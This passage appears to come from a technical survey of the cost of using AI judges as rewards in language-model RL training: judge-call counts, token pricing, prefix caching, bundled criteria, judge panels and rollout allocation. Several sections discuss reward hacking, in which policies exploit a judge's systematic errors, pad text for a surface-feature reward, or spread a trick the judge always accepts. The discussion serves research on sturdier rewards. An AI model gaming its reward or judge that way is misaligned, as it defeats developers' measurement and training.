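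The tests of reward profiling covered only simulated driving, landing, walking and robot-arm tasks, and the results were mixed. In one two-legged walking task, reward profiling lowered a standard algorithm's average return from 105 to between −35 and −18, depending on the version. In a running task, the best version raised another algorithm's return from 576 to 1,138.

With an AI judge, the comparison would use the judge's own scores, so it could catch an update that went wrong because of noise, but not one that taught the policy to exploit the judge. Their theorem for biased estimates requires the bias to shrink in proportion to $1/T$, and a judge's systematic errors do not shrink just because training lasts longer.

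## What judge calls cost in a training run

With a live judge, every training rollout needs at least one verdict. Each verdict costs money or uses GPU time, and waiting for verdicts can leave the training hardware idle.

### Counting the calls

The number of judge calls in a run is

$$N = S \times P \times G \times m \times c$$

where $S$ is the number of steps, $P$ the number of prompts per step, $G$ the number of rollouts per prompt, $m$ the number of verdicts per rollout, and $c$ the number of criteria that the judge checks in separate calls.

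Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran GRPO for 1,000 steps in their study of sycophancy. At 128 responses per step, judging each response once takes 128,000 judge calls. If the judge checked ten criteria in separate calls, the total would be 1.28 million.

Retries add to the number of judge calls. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) screened 52 language models as judges of medical answers and gave each model three attempts. Qwen3 8B still returned no usable answer on 8.2 percent of the criteria.

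### From calls to dollars

Commercial providers charge by the token, at different rates for a judge's input and output. According to Microsoft's *Making evaluations cost-efficient*, an October 2026 post about its evaluation service, output tokens typically cost 4 to 6 times as much as input tokens at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Written reasoning is expensive when output tokens cost more than input tokens. Suppose a judge reads 2,000 tokens and writes a 20-token verdict, and each output token costs five times as much as an input token. The call then costs as much as 2,100 input tokens. If the judge first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the cost rises to that of 7,100 input tokens, more than three times as much.

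The difference can be much larger in practice. In the screening by Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3.5 35B processed about as much input text as Gemma 4 31B but generated 178 times as much output and cost 26 times as much. Its labels matched the reference labels on 88.2 percent of criteria, compared with 90.0 percent for Gemma.

The same team measured the cost of grading responses from HealthBench, where each response had about 12 criteria. Their training runs used 120 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, or 96,000 rollouts in 100 steps. The table shows their measurements scaled up to a 100-step run.

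| Judge | Criteria per call | Calls | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 1.11 million | 2.05 billion | $12,800 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 1.11 million | 1.64 billion | $9,600 |
| Gemma 4 31B | up to 3 | 413,000 | 528 million | $74 |
| Gemma 4 26B | up to 3 | 413,000 | 529 million | $43 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | up to 3 | 413,000 | 591 million | $8 |

Most of the cost gap between Opus and Gemma 4 26B comes from the price per token. Opus used about four times as many tokens but cost almost 300 times as much. Opus also cost more because the researchers ran it with one criterion per call and a medium amount of reasoning. With three criteria per call and little reasoning, it would use only 1.44 times as many tokens as Gemma 4 26B, and the bill would be roughly $3,900 at Opus's average price per token in the screening.

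These figures assume that response length stays constant. In the team's runs on legal and financial questions, the average response at least doubled in length during training, so the judge had more text to process. The researchers found Opus and GPT-5.5 too expensive to use in training, so they used them only to provide reference labels for comparing the cheaper judges and to score the trained policies. Their results therefore don't show whether training with the more expensive models would have produced a better policy.

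Jev, the commercial safety judge that returns a probability instead of text, is at the other extreme. Lee and colleagues paid $1.60 to $2.20 for Jev calls in a run of 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. The run produced 76,800 rollouts, so judging cost 2 to 3 cents per thousand. The rest of the run took about six hours on one H200 GPU.

### When the judge runs on the developer's own GPUs

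A developer who hosts the judge pays for GPU-hours instead of tokens. Plesner and colleagues found that Gemma 4 26B took about half a second on an H100 GPU to grade one HealthBench response, or 14 GPU-hours for 96,000 rollouts.

Judge calls can take up more GPU time than the judge itself uses, because the other GPUs may sit idle while it runs. Wang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained a model to answer questions by searching over several rounds. A program checked the final answer, and GPT-OSS-120B judged each round to decide how to divide the credit among the rounds.

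Training took 8.8 hours on four GPUs without the judge and 11.7 hours on five with it. Wang and colleagues describe this as about 33 percent more wall-clock time, but GPU-hours rose by 66 percent, from 35.2 to 58.5. The judge's GPU accounts for 11.7 of the extra GPU-hours. The other 11.6 come from the original four GPUs, which each ran 2.9 hours longer. Some of that time may have gone into longer searches by the policy, since the two methods train different behavior.

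*DecomposeRL* (2026) trains a model to check claims by breaking them into questions, and the judge accounted for most of the GPU time. With a 32-billion-parameter judge, training took 120 hours on two H100s, one for training and one for the judge. With eight small judges of 400 million parameters each, training and judging took 48 hours on a single H100. If the runs were otherwise alike, the large judge and the waiting it caused accounted for at least 80 percent of the original 240 GPU-hours. Average accuracy on the main benchmarks fell from 86.3 to 85.8 percent with the small judges. Training those judges took another 24 GPU-hours, but the developer only has to do it once.

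Rollouts usually use most of the compute when the policy writes long responses. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that they can take 70 percent of the computing resources when responses run to 16,000 tokens. A model can read many tokens at once but must write them one at a time, so a judge that reads a long response and writes a short verdict adds relatively little. Judging uses more compute than the rollouts when the judge reasons at length about short responses. The best small reasoning judge in Liu and colleagues' experiments wrote about 1,000 tokens per verdict, while rollouts in the Jev runs were limited to 512. Even with one verdict per rollout, such a judge would write about twice as much text as the policy in those runs.

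Reserving GPUs for a judge can also waste capacity, because they sit idle whenever there is nothing to score. *RollPacker* (2025) instead runs the judge and the policy on the same GPUs. To make room for both, it keeps some of the judge's weights in main memory and loads them layer by layer while the GPUs compute.

### Waiting for the slowest verdict

In the simplest arrangement, the policy generates a batch, the judge scores it, and the optimizer updates the policy once all the scores are in. A few slow calls can therefore delay the whole step. If one call in 1,000 takes a minute, a step with 128 calls has a 12 percent chance of including one. If each of ten criteria needs its own call, the step has 1,280 calls and the chance rises to 72 percent. Group methods such as GRPO are especially vulnerable to these delays, because they cannot compute advantages for a group until every rollout in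 it has a score.

Suppose a step takes 300 seconds without a judge, and judging after generation has finished adds another 240. Over 800 steps, the judging adds about 53 hours of waiting.

Much of the delay from waiting for the judge is avoidable, because the judge can score short responses while the policy is still generating long ones. *SeekJudge* (2026) applies the same idea to models that operate a computer, judging parts of a task before the task ends. This cut the overhead, mostly time spent waiting for verdicts, from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round of interaction.

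Scoring can overlap with generation within a step without making the training data out of date. In *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025), each rollout is scored as soon as it is complete, but the system waits until the iteration ends before generating with the new policy. Every rollout in a batch therefore comes from the policy that the batch will update.

Removing the remaining wait requires overlapping steps, so that the policy starts generating the next batch before the judge has finished the current one. If generation takes 200 seconds, judging 100 and updating 50, a step takes 350 seconds when the three run one after another. If each has its own hardware and all three run continuously on successive batches, a step finishes every 200 seconds, but each batch comes from a policy that is one update old by the time the optimizer uses it. If judging took 300 seconds and the judge could handle two batches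 at once, steps would still finish every 200 seconds, but the data would be two updates old.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, describe a trade-off between idle hardware and outdated samples. The probability ratio in PPO and GRPO partly corrects for the age of the data. Long delays make this correction less reliable, so a slow judge can increase gradient variance even if its verdicts never vary. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that group baselines suit asynchronous agentic training poorly, and uses one rollout per prompt instead. A slow verdict then delays only its own rollout.

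Training can also use slightly outdated scoring criteria. *AMARIS* (2026) revises its rubrics during training by having a language model analyse every rollout, which uses 2.3 million tokens per step. Training with the old rubric during the revision removed most of the delay and changed the results by no more than 0.2 on most benchmarks.

### Reusing the shared part of the prompt

Many judge calls begin with the same text. With *prefix caching*, a provider can store its computation for that text and charge less when a later call starts the same way. Microsoft reports a discount of 50 to 90 percent of the input price, depending on the model. The match must be exact from the first token, and on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service it must cover at least 1,024 tokens.

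The order of the prompt therefore affects how much of it can be cached. Microsoft's judge prompts used to give the instructions first, then the response, then the grading criteria and examples. Because the response differed on every call, nothing after it could come from the cache. Moving the response to the end raised the cached share of prompt tokens from under 1 percent to about 70 percent on a typical day. At the stated discounts, that would cut the input bill by 35 to 63 percent. In a test of 38 cases, the new order changed no scores and reduced delays by 5 to 16 percent.

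These figures come from evaluation, not training. Microsoft notes that the saving shrinks as the changing part of the prompt grows, and responses in a training run may be several thousand tokens long. But training with a rubric allows more text to be shared between calls, because the judge processes the same response once for each criterion. The best order is then the general instructions, the policy's prompt, the response and finally the criterion, so that the text that changes least comes first.

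Suppose the instructions, prompt and response total 2,000 tokens and each of ten criteria adds 50. Ten separate calls read 20,500 tokens. With caching, the judge reads the shared 2,000 tokens at full price once and at a discount nine times. The total is equivalent to 11,500 full-price tokens at a 50 percent discount and 4,300 at a 90 percent discount. This saving requires the first call to fill the cache before the others start, so sending all ten at once to save time can lose it.

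Some of the judging work doesn't depend on the response, so it can be done before training. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, had GPT-5 write a rubric for each of their 13,000 training prompts in advance and reused it for every rollout of that prompt. They also had a language model turn explicit requirements, such as length limits and forbidden words, into small programs that check them during training without judge calls.

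### Several criteria in one call

A judge can also read the response once and return all its verdicts together. In the example above, one call with all ten criteria would use 2,500 input tokens. Microsoft reports that scoring five or six rubrics in one call reduced input tokens by 61 to 71 percent and time by 36 to 46 percent. A more compact format for the verdicts also cut output tokens by about 30 percent.

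Unlike caching, bundling changes the judge's input for each decision and can therefore change the verdict. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested six judges on 500 conversations with 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published rules for its models. They compared each judge's verdicts on a rule presented alone and in the full list. Bundling significantly changed the verdicts on 65 to 79 percent of the rules, depending on the judge, and almost all of the changes were towards leniency.

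In an example from Liao and colleagues, an assistant told a slightly drunk user to take over driving from someone drunker. GPT-OSS-120B, acting as the judge, found a violation when given only the rule against encouraging illicit behavior. When given all 57 rules, it described the advice as encouraging safe behavior and found no violation.

The researchers also compared a judge's verdict on a whole set of rules with its verdicts on each rule separately. The two disagreed in roughly 10 to 30 percent of conversations with two rules and in 40 to 80 percent with 57. Part of this increase may be due to chance, because finding a violation of any one rule is enough to contradict an overall verdict of no violations. If a judge wrongly flagged each rule 1 percent of the time, independently, 44 percent of conversations would have at least one false alarm across 57 rules. The rule-by-rule comparison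 does not have this problem. But neither comparison shows which verdict is right, and many of the largest shifts involved style, such as being concise or creative.

Asking judges for an explicit verdict on every rule made three of the six more consistent and two less consistent. Training the judge to match its separate verdicts worked better, as did rewriting the rules to state how they interact.

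Small bundles may do less harm. In the screening by Plesner and colleagues, Opus graded 110 criteria in bundles of up to three, and its verdicts matched its single-criterion verdicts on 95.5 percent of them. It credited 47 criteria when grading in bundles and 44 when grading one at a time. Opus also reasoned less in the bundled setting, so bundling may not have caused even this small difference.

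Liao and colleagues did not use the bundled verdicts to train a policy. In a group method, leniency that raises every score equally would cancel out. But if the judge misses violations of a rule, responses that break it score as well as those that follow it, so the reward doesn't train the policy to follow it. Bundling can also produce more ties, as it did in one of the settings that Zhang, Li and colleagues tested.

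Caching reduces the need to take this risk. In the ten-criterion example, input for separate calls costs 1.7 times as much as for one bundled call with a 90 percent caching discount, and 8.2 times as much without caching. A developer could also bundle the style criteria and give each safety rule its own call.

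## How to divide a fixed budget among rollouts, repeated verdicts and better judges

A developer with a fixed budget can generate more rollouts, judge each one several times, or pay for a more accurate judge. More rollouts reduce every kind of sampling noise, while repeated verdicts reduce only judge noise. Neither corrects a judge that scores the wrong responses higher, so the choice depends on the kind of errors the judge makes and on prices.

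### How many verdicts each rollout needs

Let a rollout cost $c_r$ and a verdict $c_v$. With $m$ verdicts per rollout, a budget $C$ pays for $N = C/(c_r + m c_v)$ rollouts. If the true scores have standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{true}}$, the judge noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the algorithm does not rescale advantages, the variance of the gradient estimate is roughly proportional to

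$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma^2/m}{N} = \frac{(\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma^2/m)(c_r + m c_v)}{C}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives the best number of verdicts:

$$m^* = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\sqrt{\frac{c_r}{c_v}}$$

The table shows three cases where the noise is as large as the spread of true scores. The last three columns give the budget needed for the same precision, in arbitrary units comparable only within a row.

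| Rollout cost : verdict cost | Best number of verdicts | Budget, 1 verdict | Budget, 2 verdicts | Budget, 4 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 : 1 | 2 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 1 : 1 | 1 | 4 | 4.5 | 6.25 |
| 1 : 4 | 0.5 | 10 | 13.5 | 21.25 |

Even when a rollout takes four times as much of the budget as a verdict, judging each rollout twice instead of once saves only 10 percent, and judging it four times saves nothing.

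A result of 0.5 corresponds to judging only half of the rollouts, which saves money only if something cheaper can score the rest. A rollout without a score adds nothing to the update, so judging a random half and discarding the others would raise the required budget from 10 to 12.

The formula is a simplification for illustration, not a published result. It ignores the judge's average error on each response, which extra verdicts do not reduce. The best number of verdicts can also change during a run, because $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ shrinks as the policy's responses become more alike.

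Reading the judge's probabilities, as Lee, Moon and colleagues did, can make repeated verdicts unnecessary, but *Calibrated Decision Rewards* warns that probabilities read directly from a language model are badly overconfident. It also says that the strongest judges write long critiques and sample them many times, so judging takes up a large part of the compute for each training step.

Any money left for extra rollouts is usually better spent on new prompts than on larger groups. Tang and colleagues bound the sampling error in a policy's estimated score by the sum of two terms. With $n$ prompts and $G$ rollouts per prompt, one term is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ and the other to $1/\sqrt{nG}$. Starting from eight rollouts per prompt, doubling the group size lowers this bound by 8 percent, while doubling the number of prompts lowers it by 29 percent.

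### When a better judge is worth its price

Suppose a policy succeeds half the time and two judges make random errors. The cheap judge is wrong on 25 percent of good responses and 25 percent of bad ones, and each of its verdicts costs a tenth as much as a rollout. The better judge is wrong on 10 percent of each, and each of its verdicts costs as much as a rollout. The table gives rollouts as multiples of the number needed with a perfect judge.

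| Option | Rollouts needed | Cost per rollout, with judging | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge, one verdict | 4 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| Cheap judge, five verdicts, new errors on each call | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Cheap judge, five verdicts, same errors on every call | 4 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Better judge, one verdict | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.1 |

The cheap judge is the best choice if its errors vary from call to call. If it makes the same errors each time, the extra verdicts are wasted and the better judge is cheaper overall. This comparison doesn't hold if the policy can trigger the cheap judge's errors, because more rollouts won't correct those errors.

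A better judge doesn't always need more compute. The small probe that Xie and colleagues built trained a better policy than a larger judge that wrote its verdicts, and it used far less judging time. Total training time fell by less, because the judge calls ran in parallel and the rest of training still took time. In the mathematics experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, gradient regularization also let a smaller judge match a larger one.

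### Why panels add fewer votes than judges

Combining several different judges could avoid the problem of one judge repeating its errors, but only if the judges err on different responses. If $n$ judges have equally large errors with an average pairwise correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average error is $(1 + (n-1)\rho)/n$ times that of a single judge. The panel is then worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

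independent judges. However many judges join, this number stays below $1/\rho$.

Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured these correlations for nine models from seven developers. On 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with 100 human labels, the average correlation was 0.39. The nine judges were therefore worth 2.18 independent votes, and the first five alone were worth 1.96. On 1,000 comparisons of two chatbot responses, the correlation was 0.44 and the nine judges were worth 1.99 votes.

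Choosing judges from different developers helped little. Errors had an average correlation of 0.39 between models from different developers and about 0.44 between models from the same developer. Asking the judges to reason first raised the correlation on the sentence task to 0.46. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time.

The panel was also little or no better than its best member. On the chatbot comparisons, majority voting was right 92.7 percent of the time and the best single judge 95.5 percent. On the main sentence task, the panel led by 0.2 points. A developer needs labelled data to identify the best judge, but using such data to weight the judges by accuracy hardly improved the panel.

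These correlations may not carry over to training. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be judges reading an ambiguous question the same way. Part of the correlation may also come from errors that affect all responses to a prompt equally, which a group baseline removes. Scale AI's panel of three judges at least halved the variance, which implies that the correlation between the judges' noise was at most 0.25.

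If a correlation of 0.39 did apply, and we treat the judges' errors as noise, the best number of verdicts in the first row of the allocation table would fall from 2 to 1.3. Adding a second judge would then raise the required budget slightly, from 10 to 10.2.

### Two judges inside training

Panels are largely untested as a training reward, since researchers have mostly used them for evaluation. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested pairs of judges in GRPO. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to answer medical and scientific questions, with each judge rating a response against a rubric. Besides averaging the ratings, they tried dropping rollouts on which the judges strongly disagreed, by replacing each dropped rollout's reward with the mean of the remaining rewards, which makes its advantage zero. The table shows scores on the medical benchmark HealthBench.

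| Judges used in training | Combination rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | – | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | – | 0.338 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Average, disagreements dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted by confidence, disagreements dropped | 0.364 |

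Simply averaging the two judges gave a score between those of each judge used alone, much as Kohli's results would suggest. Dropping the cases where the judges disagreed raised the score by 3 to 4 points.

The size of that gain is uncertain. On a subset of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the policy scored 0.314 with no rollouts dropped, 0.273 with 2 percent dropped, 0.330 with 5 percent and 0.301 with 9 percent. Some of these differences may be chance, since there is no obvious reason why dropping 2 percent would hurt and dropping 5 percent would help. The team also chose the threshold using this subset, which is part of the benchmark in the table. On science questions, where the team averaged five runs, the best pair of judges scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that is not statistically significant.

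The experiment also did not hold the budget fixed. Each pair of judges needed twice as many verdicts as a single judge, and the researchers did not test whether spending the extra money on more rollouts would have worked as well. They warn that dropping disagreements could remove cases in which only one judge noticed a safety problem.

### Calling the strong judge for only some rollouts

When verdicts are expensive, a cheap scorer can rate every rollout and a strong judge only some of them. If the developer picks that share $f$ at random, a simple correction keeps the average reward equal to the strong judge's score. An unjudged rollout receives the cheap score $s$, and a judged one receives

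$$s + \frac{v - s}{f}$$

where $v$ is the strong judge's verdict. For example, if the cheap score is 0.8, the verdict is 1 and the judge scores a quarter of the rollouts, the reward is 1.6 a quarter of the time and 0.8 otherwise. The average is 1. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator.

The saving depends on how well the cheap scorer predicts the strong judge's scores. Suppose a verdict costs four times as much as a rollout, the judge has no noise, and the cheap scorer is free. If the mean squared gap between the two scores is a fifth of the variance of the judge's scores, judging only a quarter of the rollouts raises the reward variance by 60 percent but cuts the cost per rollout from 5 to 2. The same precision costs 36 percent less. Exploiting the cheap scorer's errors doesn't raise a policy's average reward, but it does increase the variance.

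Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use uncertainty instead of random selection to choose which pairs of responses to send to a stronger judge (*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*). They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 6,800 human preferences to predict how much better one response is than another. The model also estimates its own uncertainty, which grows when a pair is unlike its training data. If the uncertainty exceeds a set threshold, the system asks DeepSeek-R1 to compare the two responses. RLOO needs only these pairwise comparisons because it defines a response's advantage as its average lead over the others in its group.

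On the RewardBench test of preference judgments, the small model was right 87.3 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 92.3 percent. Sending the most uncertain 42.5 percent of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 91.6 percent, while sending the same number of random pairs raised it to 89.1 percent. DeepSeek-R1 took longer on the uncertain pairs, so the saving in time was smaller than the saving in calls.

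The gains in training were smaller. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 20,000 prompts with four responses each, and measured its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests. Without the strong judge, the trained policy scored 28.1 percent. Sending the most uncertain 18.3 percent of pairs to the judge raised this to 29.8 percent, while sending a similar number of random pairs gave 28.5 percent. The researchers do not report a run in which the judge compared every pair, so it is unclear how much of the possible gain the routing achieved. Larger groups also require many more comparisons, since four responses form 6 pairs and 16 form 120.

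If the policy learns to produce responses that the small model confidently overrates, routing by uncertainty never sends those pairs to the strong judge. Also sending the strong judge a small random sample of pairs would reveal some of these errors.

### Letting a rule decide when to ask

Where a rule-based checker exists, its verdict can determine when to call a judge. *TinyV* rechecks only the answers that a mathematics checker rejects. Two language models re-examined 226,000 such answers and agreed that 38.5 percent were correct. The researchers then fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to make the same judgment. The number of judge calls falls as the policy improves and the checker accepts more answers.

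The two models gained an average of 2.6 to 2.8 points across four benchmarks, with 6 percent more training time. Most of that gain came from a new benchmark of answers that are hard for rules to check. On the other three, the models gained an average of only 0.2 and 1.6 points. The researchers also chose training problems on which the checker was known to reject right answers, so the benefit would probably be smaller with ordinary data.

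The extra check helps partly by recovering groups in which the rules marked every answer wrong. Early in training, this happened in about 50 percent of groups, compared with only 35 percent under the language-model labels. But any answer that the small model accepts after the rules reject it could be a false positive, and when Huang and colleagues used a fine-tuned judge in the same role, the policy learned to exploit it.

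### Replacing the judge with a cheap measure

Counting words or matching phrases takes almost no compute, but a policy can easily raise such a score without improving its answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on yes/no legal questions, rewarding three surface features of legal writing. The reward rose steadily while accuracy fell from 50.0 to 7.2 percent. The policy wrote increasingly long text until it ran out of space for its answer line, and these missing answers account for the entire drop. Accuracy started at about the level expected from guessing, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether the policy lost any legal knowledge.

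Measures that take little compute can help when they are closer to the goal. *LexReward* (2026) rewarded legal writing style using word overlap with a reference text. This improved the policy, but less than a trained reward model did.

A reward that takes little compute can also break tied scores without teaching the task. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), the original sparse reward gave only about 6.5 percent of GRPO groups a meaningful gradient. A finer reward based on retrieval signals alone fixed that, but two independent judges rated the resulting answers below those from every run that included an expert-derived rubric. The added gradients trained the policy to raise its retrieval scores instead of improving its answers.

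Another option is to have a language model write a program to do the judging. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) tested this outside training, on deciding whether documents are relevant to a search topic. Programs written for each topic agreed with reference labels about as well as language-model judges did. A classifier based on word features did much worse, and a single program for all topics did worse still. The topic-specific programs became cheaper than a language-model judge at about 200 to 350 documents per topic. If the same costs applied to training with eight rollouts per prompt, a program written for one prompt would become cheaper only after 25 to 44 passes over that prompt. Because the program stays fixed, the policy would also have plenty of time to learn to exploit its errors.

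### Moving rollouts between prompts

The number of rollouts can also differ between prompts. With pass/fail rewards and a success probability of $p$, the reward variance is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when the policy succeeds half the time. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, show that under simplifying assumptions, a prompt's contribution to the gradient variance in RLOO is proportional to

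$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n-1}$$

for $n$ rollouts. They predict $p$ from earlier results on similar prompts and choose the allocation that minimizes the total. For two prompts with success rates of 50 and 10 percent and 18 rollouts to share, the best split is 11 and 7. This lowers the total variance by 6 percent compared with an even split.

Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, use a few pilot rollouts to measure the policy's success rate on each prompt. If 12.5 to 75 percent of these succeed, the prompt receives the rest of its rollouts. Otherwise the method skips it for now. With 64 or 128 rollouts per prompt, GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many rollouts as this method to reach a target accuracy. With 16 per prompt, GRPO needed at most 1.4 times as many, and in two of four settings it needed almost the same number.

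*Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can stop sampling a prompt once it has produced both a right and a wrong answer, and give the remaining rollouts to prompts whose rewards are still identical. The paper reports that this improves on GRPO with the same number of rollouts. Whether to keep sampling a prompt that has produced no right answers depends on its difficulty. If the policy solves a problem 10 percent of the time, eight more attempts have a 57 percent chance of producing a right answer. At a success rate of 2 percent, the chance is only 15 percent, and it may be better to wait until the policy has improved.

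*Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (Zong, Wang and Jiang, 2026) spreads one budget over the whole run, so rollouts saved early can go to prompts that become useful later. For each prompt, the method keeps a probability distribution over the success rate $p$ and calculates the expected value of $p(1-p)$. A prompt receives rollouts when their estimated value exceeds a threshold, which rises if the run is using its budget too fast.

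### Whether judge noise misleads these methods

All four teams designed their methods around pass/fail correctness rewards. Nguyen and colleagues explicitly assume that rule-based checkers prevent miscalibrated rewards. With an AI judge, a prompt's acceptance rate is $f_+ + Jp$ instead of $p$. A judge that accepts 10 percent of wrong answers therefore makes an impossible prompt look like one the policy solves 10 percent of the time.

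This would undermine the pilot stage that Kim and colleagues use. With eight pilot rollouts, 57 percent of impossible prompts would pass the filter, compared with none if the checker were perfect. Using 32 pilot rollouts would reduce this to 40 percent. But if the judge accepted 20 percent of wrong answers, which is above the filter's lower limit of 12.5 percent, the same increase in rollouts would raise the share of impossible prompts that pass from 83 to 91 percent.

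The method of Moradi Kalarde and colleagues would err in the other direction. A false positive on a hard prompt would make that prompt's rewards look diverse, so the method could stop before the policy had found a right answer. In the approach of Zong and colleagues, marking one of eight wrong answers as right would raise a prompt's estimated value by 78 percent if every success rate were initially assumed to be equally likely.

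Nguyen and colleagues are in one sense right to use the acceptance rate, because false positives add variance to the gradient and more rollouts reduce it. But if the policy cannot solve a prompt at all, skipping that prompt removes the same variance without using any rollouts.

Judging each pilot rollout twice would help separate noise from real differences between responses. If the two verdicts are independent for a given response, their covariance across the prompt's rollouts estimates how much the judge's average verdict varies between responses, excluding noise. The expected covariance is zero for an impossible prompt with random judging errors. For a prompt that the policy solves half the time, it is 0.16 if the judge makes 10 percent errors each way. Tencent's stability filter for rubric criteria also relies on distinguishing noise from real differences. Eight rollouts would give only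 a rough estimate, so a developer would have to combine results from several visits to the prompt.

Judging each response twice would not expose an error that the policy can trigger. If half of the responses to a prompt contain a trick that the judge always accepts and the rest fail, the two verdicts on each response agree, and the variance across responses is at its maximum. Methods that favour high-variance prompts would then spend more rollouts on this prompt while the trick is spreading. Once every response contained the trick, Kim and colleagues' method would classify the prompt as solved and stop sampling it.
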